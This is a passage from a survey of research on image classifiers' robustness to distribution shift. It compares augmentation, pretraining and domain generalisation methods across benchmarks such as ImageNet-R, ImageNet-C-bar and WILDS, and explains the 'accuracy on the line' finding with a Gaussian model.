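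Some simple augmentations did help on single YTBB-Robust frames. Training ResNet-50 on JPEG-compressed images raised its accuracy there by 6.3 points and gave it 5.4 points of effective robustness. Training it on images with Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 4.0 points and gave it 3.6 points of effective robustness. YouTube's video compression might partly explain these gains, but the researchers left the cause open. The same methods did not help consistently on the other natural shifts.

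### What the reviewers objected to

In a published review of the paper by Taori and colleagues, one anonymous NeurIPS reviewer thought that ImageNet was too carefully curated to reveal much about natural variation. The researchers replied that almost all earlier work on robustness had used ImageNet. That is a good reason to use it in a survey of earlier work, but the results still might not hold for other datasets.

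Another reviewer doubted that a fitted line was the best way to control for accuracy, and asked what to do if results on a future test set did not fall on a line. The researchers answered that any curve that fitted the standard models well would work. The reviewer also asked which model should be the baseline for relative robustness when the intervention is itself a new architecture, which the definition doesn't specify.

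A reviewer who called the paper "a landmark study" objected to ImageNetV2 as the main example because biased matching could explain most of its accuracy drop. The researchers pointed out that trained people had been equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the reviewer still preferred ObjectNet. Using ObjectNet would have made the main result starker, because robustness to corruptions correlates even less with robustness on ObjectNet than with robustness on ImageNetV2.

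The same reviewer complained that the paper discussed natural shifts in general when the researchers had tested only some of them. The tests included no paintings or sculptures, for example, and results on ImageNet-R had just shown that some interventions help with those. The researchers added ImageNet-R to their tests before publication.

### The dispute over renditions

Hendrycks and colleagues presented their ImageNet-R results as "clear evidence against the hypothesis that robustness interventions cannot help" with natural shifts. They attributed that hypothesis to a draft by Taori and colleagues, whose first version, from 2019, had results only for ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The published paper makes the weaker claim that there is "often little to no transfer", and its own tests confirm that DeepAugment with AugMix works on renditions:

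| Model | $\rho$ on ImageNet-R (points) | $\rho$ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best model with extra data | 29.1 | At most 2.1 for any such model |
| Best adversarially trained model | 22.7 | −0.1 to 0.6 for models of this family |
| ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 11.2 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 10.2 | −0.08 |

The difference remains after accounting for the greater room for improvement on ImageNet-R, where ordinary models lose around 50 points, compared with only about 10 on ImageNetV2. A rough calculation from the two papers suggests that DeepAugment with AugMix recovered about a fifth of ResNeXt-101's expected accuracy loss on ImageNet-R, compared with 2% or 3% on ImageNetV2.

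Most of the apparent contradictions arise because studies test different shifts. DeepAugment with AugMix can improve accuracy on cartoons and embroidery but not on new, ordinary photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves found that augmentation hardly helped with French storefronts or clothes seen from new angles.

The results for adversarial training differ because the models differ. In the tests by Hendrycks's group, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 made more mistakes on renditions than an ordinary ResNet-50. The model with a $\rho$ of 22.7 is a larger network with added layers that filter noise out of its intermediate values, and its relative robustness was 5.7 points. The most accurate model without extra data also used a form of adversarial training, called AdvProp. It reached 57.8%, compared with 52.1% for ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix, but it started from a more accurate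 network, and its effective robustness was only 7.5 points.

The two groups also agree that pretraining on Instagram images helped enormously with renditions, while pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped little. They disagree about whether to call the Instagram gain robustness. Taori and colleagues do, with a caveat about possible domain contamination, and they had asked the dataset's creators for more information. Hendrycks and colleagues do not, because of the same possible contamination.

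Researchers disagree about whether tests with corrupted images measure robustness in general. Hendrycks and colleagues call their results on ImageNet-R and real blurry photographs "a resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.35 between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-R, although it was 0.76 among interventions other than adversarial training. "Resounding validation" goes too far, because ImageNet-C seems useful for choosing an augmentation method for renditions but is a poor guide for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

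### Whether robust models are better starting points for other tasks

All of these tests used ImageNet's own categories, but developers often fine-tune ImageNet models for other tasks, where the models' robustness may not be useful.

In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) compared 39 models on 23 measures of robustness. They then fine-tuned each model on 19 other tasks, including classifying medical and satellite images, with 1,000 labelled examples per task. Average robustness correlated with average accuracy on the new tasks at 0.73, but ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on those tasks just as well. When the researchers subtracted ImageNet accuracy from robustness, which gives the generalisation gap with its sign reversed, the correlation fell to 0.12. That figure is only a rough estimate because subtraction is a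 cruder correction than a fitted line.

The robustness measures agreed closely. The median rank correlation between them was 0.9, and ImageNet accuracy explained 75.2% of their variation, as Djolonga and colleagues reported in the first version of the paper. The remaining variation was roughly one-dimensional, which seems hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness has many separate parts. But the models differed mainly in size, architecture and pretraining. None of the model families listed in the paper was trained on corruptions or with AugMix or DeepAugment, the methods that most clearly raise scores on some shifts and not others.

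In a separate experiment, the researchers pretrained a large network on 13 million images instead of 1 million, and for ten times as many steps. Its error fell by 25% to 39% on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the ImageNet-Vid frames, and by 17% on the YouTube frames. Training longer on only 1 million images raised the error on ImageNetV2 by 4.9%, so the longer training helped only with more data.

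These are large gains in relative robustness, but they don't show effective robustness. A network of the same design, pretrained on the same ImageNet-21K collection, was 1.4 points below the line on ImageNetV2 (bottom row of the table on extra data). On that test set, at least, the extra data seems to have helped by making the network more accurate in general.

### Whether robustness survives fine-tuning

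A model that copes with noisy photographs on ImageNet might lose that ability when a developer retrains it. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested this on object detection, where a model draws boxes around objects, and semantic segmentation, where it labels every pixel. They could apply ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to the images in both tasks because the corruptions are programs.

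They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with two trained on altered images, one using DeepAugment and AugMix and the other using ANT, which adds noise. They also included Swin-T, a vision transformer of similar size with no robustness training. They measured the share of its clean score that each model lost on corrupted images. For example, a 36% loss would take a detector from a score of 40 to about 26.

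The researchers first froze the pretrained network and trained only the new parts needed for each task. The table gives the losses:

| Model | Detection, noise | Detection, blur | Segmentation, noise | Segmentation, blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 36% | 44% | 49% | 29% |
| with ANT | 22% | 39% | 18% | 23% |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 16% | 29% | 20% | 19% |
| Swin-T | 18% | 38% | 14% | 24% |

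The robustness training clearly carried over here, but developers usually fine-tune the whole network because that gives better accuracy. When Yamada and Otani did this, the two robust ResNets still lost less than the ordinary one in detection and segmentation. Swin-T lost the least, even though the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix had been the most robust of the four on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10, a classification task with ten categories, the robust ResNets did no better than the ordinary one after fine-tuning.

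Yamada and Otani's explanation is that fine-tuning overwrites what a network learned from altered images but leaves its architecture intact. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because it includes only one kind of transformer and one convolutional network, and they trained the two with different settings for detection and segmentation.

Results from adversarial training also suggest caution about relying on ImageNet scores. Among four ResNet-50s trained against attacks of different strengths, the one trained against the weakest attacks was the most robust on ImageNet-C, but after fine-tuning for detection and segmentation, it lost the largest share of its score. The other three lost a smaller share but started with lower accuracy on clean images.

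In a further test on detection, a smaller learning rate, which changes the network less at each step, preserved more of the network's robustness. But it lowered the scores on clean and corrupted images.

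## Training methods compared across many kinds of shift

DeepAugment and AugMix together helped greatly with cartoons and embroidery but hardly at all with ImageNetV2. Training on altered images teaches a model to ignore the alteration, but sometimes only within the range used in training. For example, training on images rotated by up to 10° may not prepare a model for larger angles (Modas, 2022, *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*).

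Researchers first compared augmentations on different corruptions to find out how far such gains reach, because they can calculate exactly what a corruption does to an image. They then compared many training methods on many datasets in larger studies, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other.

### Why training on noise can make fog harder

An image can be described as a sum of waves of brightness. In a photograph of a beach, the gradual change from sea to sky is low-frequency, and the grains of sand are high-frequency. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used this description to explain why an augmentation can help with one corruption and hurt with another.

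Natural photographs have most of their content at low frequencies. Random noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it mainly disturbs the fine detail, where the photograph has little content. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies. Yin and colleagues proposed that a network trained on noisy images learns to rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which makes it more vulnerable to fog.

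Researchers trained three versions of ResNet-50 and tested them on 12 of ImageNet-C's corruptions, applied in memory. AutoAugment is a mixture of image operations that an automatic search selected for accuracy on ordinary photographs. The researchers removed its brightness and contrast operations because ImageNet-C includes both as corruptions.

| Accuracy on | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
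| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean photographs | 76.2% | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 58.0% |
| Frosted glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 50.7% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 56.6% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 65.3% |
| Average of 12 corruptions | 50.9% | 57.4% | 58.8% |

Training on noise raised the average by 6.5 points but lowered scores by about 10 points on fog and 9 on contrast. AutoAugment had a similar average but helped with every corruption except zoom blur.

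In a more direct test, the researchers added noise of a fixed strength, limited to a chosen frequency band, to CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the one trained on noise in the lowest band, but the noise-trained network did far better at high frequencies.

Frequency isn't the whole explanation, because training on low-frequency noise didn't help with fog. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequency content as fog, its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies, because most of the useful content of a photograph is there. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, later found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture,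 so the same explanation may not fit every model.

Yin and colleagues also trained networks on a dozen corruptions, nearly all of those in CIFAR-10-C, and tested them on one left out of training. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from an ordinary network's 54.3% to 90.2%, as expected, since the training included other kinds of noise. Accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, and on brightness it fell slightly, though the ordinary network had less room to improve on those two.

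### How close the training images come to the test images

Benchmark users usually remove the test corruptions from their augmentations, as Yin and colleagues did. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this is not enough. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a photograph produces an image that looks much like motion blur, so this augmentation can help with motion blur even when motion blur itself has been removed from training.

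To measure such similarity, they ran images through an ordinary classifier and took the list of numbers, or features, from its last hidden layer. For an alteration $t$, they calculated

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)]$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$. So $f(t)$ is the average change that the alteration makes to the features. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

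$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}} = \min_{a \in A} \lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \rVert$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the alterations that the method produces, and $c$ ranges over random versions of the corruption. The distance is small if even one sampled alteration comes close to the average corruption.

Suppose there are only two features and the average motion blur is at (4, 0). One method produces alterations at (1, 0), (0, 3) and (4, 1), and another always produces (2, 0). Comparing averages puts the second method closer to the blur, at a distance of 2 versus about 2.7, but the first method's closest sample is only 1 away. Mintun and colleagues use the closest sample because networks can learn from rare examples. When they trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

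They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 combinations of nine simple operations. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, with brightness among the exceptions.

#### ImageNet-C-bar

If augmentations succeed because they resemble the benchmark, their gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and built ImageNet-C-bar (ImageNet-$\overline{C}$) from the ten least similar to ImageNet-C, including checkerboards, sparkles and concentric waves. They fixed the selection method before looking at how the augmentations performed, and adjusted the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same average error as on ImageNet-C.

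The table shows how many points each method took off ResNet-50's error. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image.

| Method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Style transfer | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| ANT | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
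| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform similarly on ImageNet-C, but AugMix's gain on the new corruptions is almost five times Patch Gaussian's. The figures for ANT and the two DeepAugment models are less exact because those were public models trained with different settings from the baseline.

Five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation, including a vision transformer and the ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram, did between 3.4 points better and 1.1 points worse on the new test set than on ImageNet-C, so the new set isn't simply harder.

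The true shrinkage may be larger. AugMix's largest gain, 25 points, was on a type of noise that scatters dark pixels over the image. Mintun and colleagues say this noise is conceptually similar to ImageNet-C's impulse noise and that their distance measure may have failed to capture the similarity. On the other nine corruptions, AugMix's gain averages only about 3 points and Patch Gaussian's is close to zero.

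Similarity doesn't explain everything, though. Style transfer looks nothing like any corruption in ImageNet-C, yet it lost two thirds of its gain.

Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity could also explain why Hendrycks's group and Taori's group disagreed about synthetic benchmarks, since gains on altered images should carry over to real ones that look similar. They did not test this on real images. A small experiment in *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of generated images in which a shift gradually gets stronger, is consistent with their suggestion. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on a mixture of these images and ordinary ImageNet photographs improved its accuracy on a real shifted dataset without a significant loss on ImageNet.

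### Ordinary training against specialised methods

Besides augmentation, researchers use domain generalisation methods, which try to learn what several sources of training data, called domains, have in common. The PACS dataset, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Researchers train a model on three of these domains and test it on the fourth.

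Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared eight domain generalisation methods with ordinary training, which pools the domains and minimises the average error. They gave every method the same networks and the same search over training settings, with 20 random trials for each test domain. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total on seven datasets.

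The table shows accuracy on the unseen domain for ordinary training and four of the methods. CORAL makes the average and spread of a network's features match across domains. Mixup trains on blends of images from two domains. IRM looks for features for which the same final classifier works best in every domain, and DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average of seven datasets |
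| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 85.7% | 67.5% | 47.2% | 41.2% | 67.0% |
| CORAL | 86.0% | 68.6% | 46.4% | 41.8% | 67.2% |
| Mixup | 84.3% | 69.0% | 48.9% | 39.6% | 67.1% |
| IRM | 84.4% | 66.6% | 47.9% | 35.7% | 66.0% |
| DRO | 84.1% | 66.9% | 47.0% | 33.7% | 65.5% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. Mixup gained 1.5 points on Office-Home, which has pictures of everyday objects in different styles, and lost 1.6 on the much larger DomainNet.

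Ordinary training also beat the best earlier published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. On PACS it scored 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best specialised method. But it used ResNet-50, while most earlier work on PACS had used the smaller ResNet-18, so the specialised methods might have improved just as much with a larger network.

#### Choosing the settings

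A developer with no examples from the new domain can't tune a method on it, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing settings. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy when settings were chosen by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, 63.8% when they were chosen on a domain left out of training, and 68.9% when they were chosen on the test domain itself.

How settings are chosen matters most on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the label. IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% when settings were chosen on the training domains, but 70.2% and 58.5% when they were chosen on the test domain. IRM's large advantage on this dataset therefore depends on access to test-domain labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

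### Three shifts made from the same images

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained over 85,000 models with 19 methods and found that pretraining and augmentation often gave large gains over a plain ResNet.

They used six image datasets that record several attributes of each image. Four of them, dSprites, MPI3D, Shapes3D and SmallNORB, show simple objects. The other two are Camelyon17, which has tissue images from different hospitals, and iWildCam, which has photographs of animals from automatic cameras. One attribute was the label, such as an object's shape, and another, such as its colour, was the source of the shift.

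In the test data, every combination of the two attributes was equally common. The researchers changed the training data in three ways:

- spurious correlation: colour usually indicates shape, for instance because most hearts are red
- low-data drift: some colours are rare
- unseen data shift: some colours are missing

The best method depended on the shift. CycleGAN, a network that changes an attribute of training images, such as colour, worked best against spurious correlations. Pretraining on ImageNet worked best when some attribute values were rare in the training data, and was among the best methods when some were missing.

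The best method also depended on the dataset. For missing values, pretraining was best on the datasets of simple objects but not on the two realistic datasets. On Camelyon17, augmentation or DANN (a domain generalisation method) did best, and on iWildCam the best models were a vision transformer and a very simple network without convolutions. Random colour changes were essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D but harmful on Camelyon17's tissue images. Domain generalisation methods sometimes helped, but were rarely much better than ordinary augmentation.

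Even swapping the attribute to be predicted with the one that shifted could change the result. On dSprites, every method generalised perfectly when the task was to name the colour of unfamiliar shapes instead of the shape of objects in unfamiliar colours.

### Several shifts at once

Distribution shifts can occur together, as when a camera in a new forest photographs both an unfamiliar background and an unusual mix of species. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) extends the design of Wiles and colleagues to such combinations. It evaluates 26 algorithms on eight datasets, with more than 100,000 models.

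The researchers built controlled shifts from five datasets: dSprites, Shapes3D, SmallNORB, CelebA (faces) and DeepFashion (clothes). In each, they chose one attribute as the label and three others to shift. Single shifts apply one of the three kinds of shift to one attribute, giving nine versions of each dataset. Combined shifts apply different kinds to different attributes, giving 24 more.

In dSprites, for example, the training data might have a spurious correlation between shape and color, with red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts in all but 1% of the images. If the training images also have only orange and green backgrounds, purple backgrounds in the test data add an unseen shift. The five datasets give 165 pairs of training and test data. Three realistic datasets with uncontrolled shifts, iWildCam, Camelyon17 and fMoW (satellite images from different years and regions), bring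 the total to 168.

Combined shifts were harder than single ones on average. Spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, and adding other shifts to it barely lowered accuracy further.

The next table gives average accuracy under shift for each group of methods, with and without ImageNet pretraining. De-biasing methods target spurious correlations, and worst-case methods target rare groups. Single-domain methods make a model less dependent on the style of its training images, and invariance methods try to remove features that vary within the training data.

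| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Realistic, from scratch | Realistic, pretrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain ResNet18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Plain ResNet50 | 60.1% | 82.6% | 52.6% | 67.8% |
| Augmentation | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| De-biasing | 64.7% | 77.8% | 47.9% | 61.5% |
| Worst-case | 61.6% | 78.5% | 44.3% | 63.3% |
| Single-domain | 63.2% | 80.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% |
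| Invariance | 60.5% | 81.0% | 47.6% | 63.9% |

#### Results from scratch

Without pretraining, augmentation beat the plain ResNet18 by 7.4 points on the controlled datasets. De-biasing beat it by 2.3 points, and the other groups of methods were within two points of it.

On the realistic datasets, augmentation scored 2.7 points lower than the plain ResNet18. Most of the loss came from Camelyon17, where accuracy fell from 82.8% to 74.2%. Accuracy on the satellite images rose from 27.1% to 29.7%. These results, from models trained from scratch, don't support Jeon and colleagues' conclusion that augmentation performs best overall on realistic data as well as synthetic data.

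#### Results with pretraining

Pretraining raised the plain ResNet18's accuracy by 19.1 points on the controlled datasets, far more than any other method. This is probably partly because most of the training sets had only about 50 to 1,600 images, which left a network trained from scratch with little to learn from.

After pretraining, augmentation added only 2.2 points on the controlled datasets. The standard ImageNet random crops added 6.8 points when models were trained from scratch, but lowered scores by 1.0 point after pretraining.

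On the realistic datasets, augmentation beat the plain pretrained ResNet18 by 6.7 points, but some of this gain may come from a larger network. The paper lists ResNet18 as the backbone of every method, but it reports the same memory use on iWildCam for ResNet50 and all four augmentation methods, more than three times that of ResNet18. If the augmented models were really ResNet50s, they should be compared with the plain pretrained ResNet50, which they beat by only half a point.

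Jeon and colleagues also tested models that can classify images without training on the task, including GPT-4o. These models, which are now old, averaged 82.3% on the controlled datasets but only 32.2% on the realistic ones. Unfamiliar material seems to have been much of the problem, since fine-tuning raised LLaVA-1.5 from 4.6% to 91.1% on iWildCam.

### Does a method that helps on one shift help on others?

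Jeon and colleagues conclude that a method that improves generalisation under one kind of shift tends to help under others, even if it was designed for only one. They measured relative robustness, the average change in accuracy compared with ResNet18, and did not subtract the gain that better in-distribution accuracy would predict. Augmentation also raised accuracy when there was no shift, so at least part of its gain was a general improvement in accuracy.

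Averaging over datasets can also hide failures. L2D, one of the single-domain methods, changes the style of training images. It had the best Camelyon17 score among the pretrained models, 94.9% compared with 86.8% for the plain ResNet50. But it scored 2.7 points below the plain ResNet50 on iWildCam and 4.1 points below it on the satellite images.

The finding is consistent with Wiles and colleagues' result that no method was always best, because a method can help with every shift without ranking first on any of them.

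For *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input: recognising actions from video and sound, diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, and judging sentiment from video, sound and text. One method, MBCD, did best on one set of kitchen videos, where it beat ordinary training by 5.1 points using video and sound, but it came last on the motor task, 0.8 points below ordinary training.

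Dong and colleagues emphasise such reversals and describe the gains over ordinary training as marginal. But their main results cover ten combinations of dataset and input, and three of the eight specialised methods had higher average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten. The best of these, MOOSA, gained between 1.0 and 8.3 points. This is evidence that gains transfer across quite different tasks, although every method lost a lot of accuracy when the researchers corrupted or removed one of the inputs.

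### Why the studies disagree

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz appear to conflict with the later studies mostly because the baselines differ. In their "ordinary training", they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 and used random crops, flips and colour changes on every dataset except the two made up of digits. Wiles and colleagues counted pretraining and augmentation as methods to compare with a plain ResNet. Both studies found that specialised methods add little to a well-trained network.

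Specialised training methods seem to help even less when pretraining is stronger. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) compares several of them with just training a new final layer on a pretrained network, and finds that they often do about the same or worse when that network is strong. The paper reports that its own new method is an exception, which is a reason for some caution. It also finds that methods tend to work best on the type of network their developers used.

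Tuning and other setup details can change results by more than most methods do. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists published scores for ordinary training and CORAL next to a new run of each. On Terra Incognita, a set of wild animal photographs from different locations, CORAL was 1.5 points ahead in the published scores but 7.4 points behind in the new run. On Office-Home, its lead shrank from 2.2 points to 0.2.

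But Wiles and colleagues searched over settings for every method in the same way, so tuning and pretraining can't explain why the best method changed from one shift to another in their study. The shifts themselves must account for much of the difference there. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) shows this in a simple test on gene data. Methods that protect against the shifts in the training data were best when the test data had only those shifts, and the ranking changed as the share of new shifts grew.

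How models rank on robustness can depend on the strength of a shift as well as its kind. *CNS-Bench* tests models on ImageNet-C's contrast corruption at seven strengths, and their ranking changed from one strength to another. Two studies could therefore rank the same models differently if they used the same corruption at different strengths.

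## Why accuracy on shifted images usually follows ordinary accuracy, and when it does not

A model's ordinary accuracy often predicts its accuracy under shift very closely, although the best method can change with the kind and strength of the shift. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues compared more than 3,000 image models and found that, on many shifts, plotting shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy put the models close to a single line. But on some datasets the relationship is weak or absent, and on a few, models with higher ordinary accuracy tend to have lower accuracy under shift.

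### How closely models follow the line

For each pair of datasets, the researchers trained many models on the first, tested them on held-out examples from both, and plotted one accuracy against the other. They rescaled both axes with the probit, $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function $\Phi$. The probit, which works much like the logit, maps 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 97.7% to about 2.

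Some of the shifts come from WILDS, a collection of datasets whose shifts arise in real applications. On FMoW, models train on satellite images from 2002 to 2013, and their shifted score is their accuracy on images from 2016 to 2018 in the region of the world where they do worst. On iWildCam, the shifted test uses photos from wildlife cameras at new locations. On Camelyon17, models predict whether a small patch of tissue from a new hospital contains a tumour.

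The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains.

| Trained on | Tested on | $R^2$ | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a repeat of the original collection process | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another repeat | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 | 790 |
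| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects (computer-rendered objects) | New lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, after ImageNet pretraining | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

The CIFAR-10 models ranged from neural networks to much older methods, such as nearest neighbours, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images. The old methods were less accurate but fell on the same line. The fit is much weaker for iWildCam than for the rest, and the line leaves almost half of the variation unexplained for models trained from scratch.

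Miller and colleagues also varied the size and settings of their CIFAR-10 models, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained others on 1% to 80% of the images. The $R^2$ between accuracy on CIFAR-10 and accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 was 0.99 each time. A good network stopped early and a weaker one trained to the end will score about the same under shift if their ordinary accuracy is the same. They found the same pattern on CINIC-10, images with added fog, YCB-Objects and FMoW.

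Older theory did not predict this. It typically gives a bound such as

$$|\mathrm{acc}_D(f) - \mathrm{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

where $D$ is the training distribution, $D'$ the shifted one and $d$ a distance between them. If the bound is 20 points, a model with 90% ID accuracy could have any shifted accuracy from 70% up. Real models lose a lot of accuracy, but the amount they lose is predictable.

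### Where the line is loose or missing

Camelyon17 is the clearest exception. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% (chance level) to 95% at the new hospital. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor ImageNet pretraining removed this spread, but strong data augmentation reduced it considerably.

Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, which explains why accuracy can drop but not why it varies so much between models that are equally accurate on ordinary images. Miller and colleagues suspected that similar images were part of the cause. Many patches come from the same slide, so a model that misreads one slide's stain may get all of that slide's patches wrong, and accuracy on a large test set then varies as it would on a smaller one. When they filled a CIFAR-10 test set with altered copies of a few images, accuracy on shifted images became much more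 variable. Doing the same to the training set had a much smaller effect.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise also departed from the linear trend, with an $R^2$ of 0.44, although fog on the same images gave 0.990. Accuracy followed a linear trend more closely for the corruptions in ImageNet-C than for their counterparts in CIFAR-10-C, and the researchers did not know why.

On iWildCam, the line relating shifted accuracy to ordinary accuracy was different for models pretrained on ImageNet than for models trained from scratch. The pretrained models' line also depended on weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. On CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW, pretraining only moved models further along the same line as models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that pretraining on ImageNet makes models better at handling different camera angles, which would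 help with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images taken from directly overhead.

Models that were not fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 also deviated from the line. ImageNet classifiers applied directly to CIFAR-10 images and CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, both lost less accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 than the line predicted. This suggests that training on CIFAR-10 itself causes part of the usual drop.

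### A Gaussian model of the line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model that produces a line and also predicts one way to break it. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a list of $d$ features,

$$x \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu y,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

The two classes are thus round clouds of points centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight, collected in $\theta$, and predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. It is right when $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive. That quantity is normally distributed with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert$, so

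$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D) = \frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The shift moves the centres and changes the spread:

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma$$

Here $\alpha$ shrinks or stretches the useful signal, $\gamma$ changes the spread, and $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1. Putting the new values into the formula for accuracy gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

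The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. The second depends on the angle between $\theta$ and $\Delta$. A random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost at right angles to any direction fixed in advance, so this term is usually tiny. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its size is at most

$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

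Suppose $\alpha = 0.7$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = \sigma = 1$. If a classifier has 95% ID accuracy, the probit of that accuracy is 1.645. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.151, which corresponds to 87.5% accuracy under shift. With 100,000 features, the true figure has a 95% chance of being within 0.1 percentage points of this, but with 100 features the 95% margin grows to about 3 points.

The argument requires the classifier $\theta$ to be independent of the shift $\Delta$. The linear trend can fail if an adversary chooses the shift after seeing the classifiers. It can also fail if the pretraining data contains information about the shift, which may have happened on iWildCam.

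#### The change in covariance that breaks the line

In real images, some features vary much more than others. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary within a class, the probit of ID accuracy becomes $\theta^\top\mu / \sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}$. Adding independent noise of variance $s^2$ to every feature changes the covariance to $\Sigma + s^2 I$, and

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D'})}{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_D)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2 / \theta^\top\Sigma\theta}}$$

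This ratio is the slope from before, but it now depends on $\theta$, so different classifiers have different slopes. If the new covariance is the old one multiplied by a constant $c$, the ratio is $1/\sqrt{c}$ for every classifier and the linear relationship still holds.

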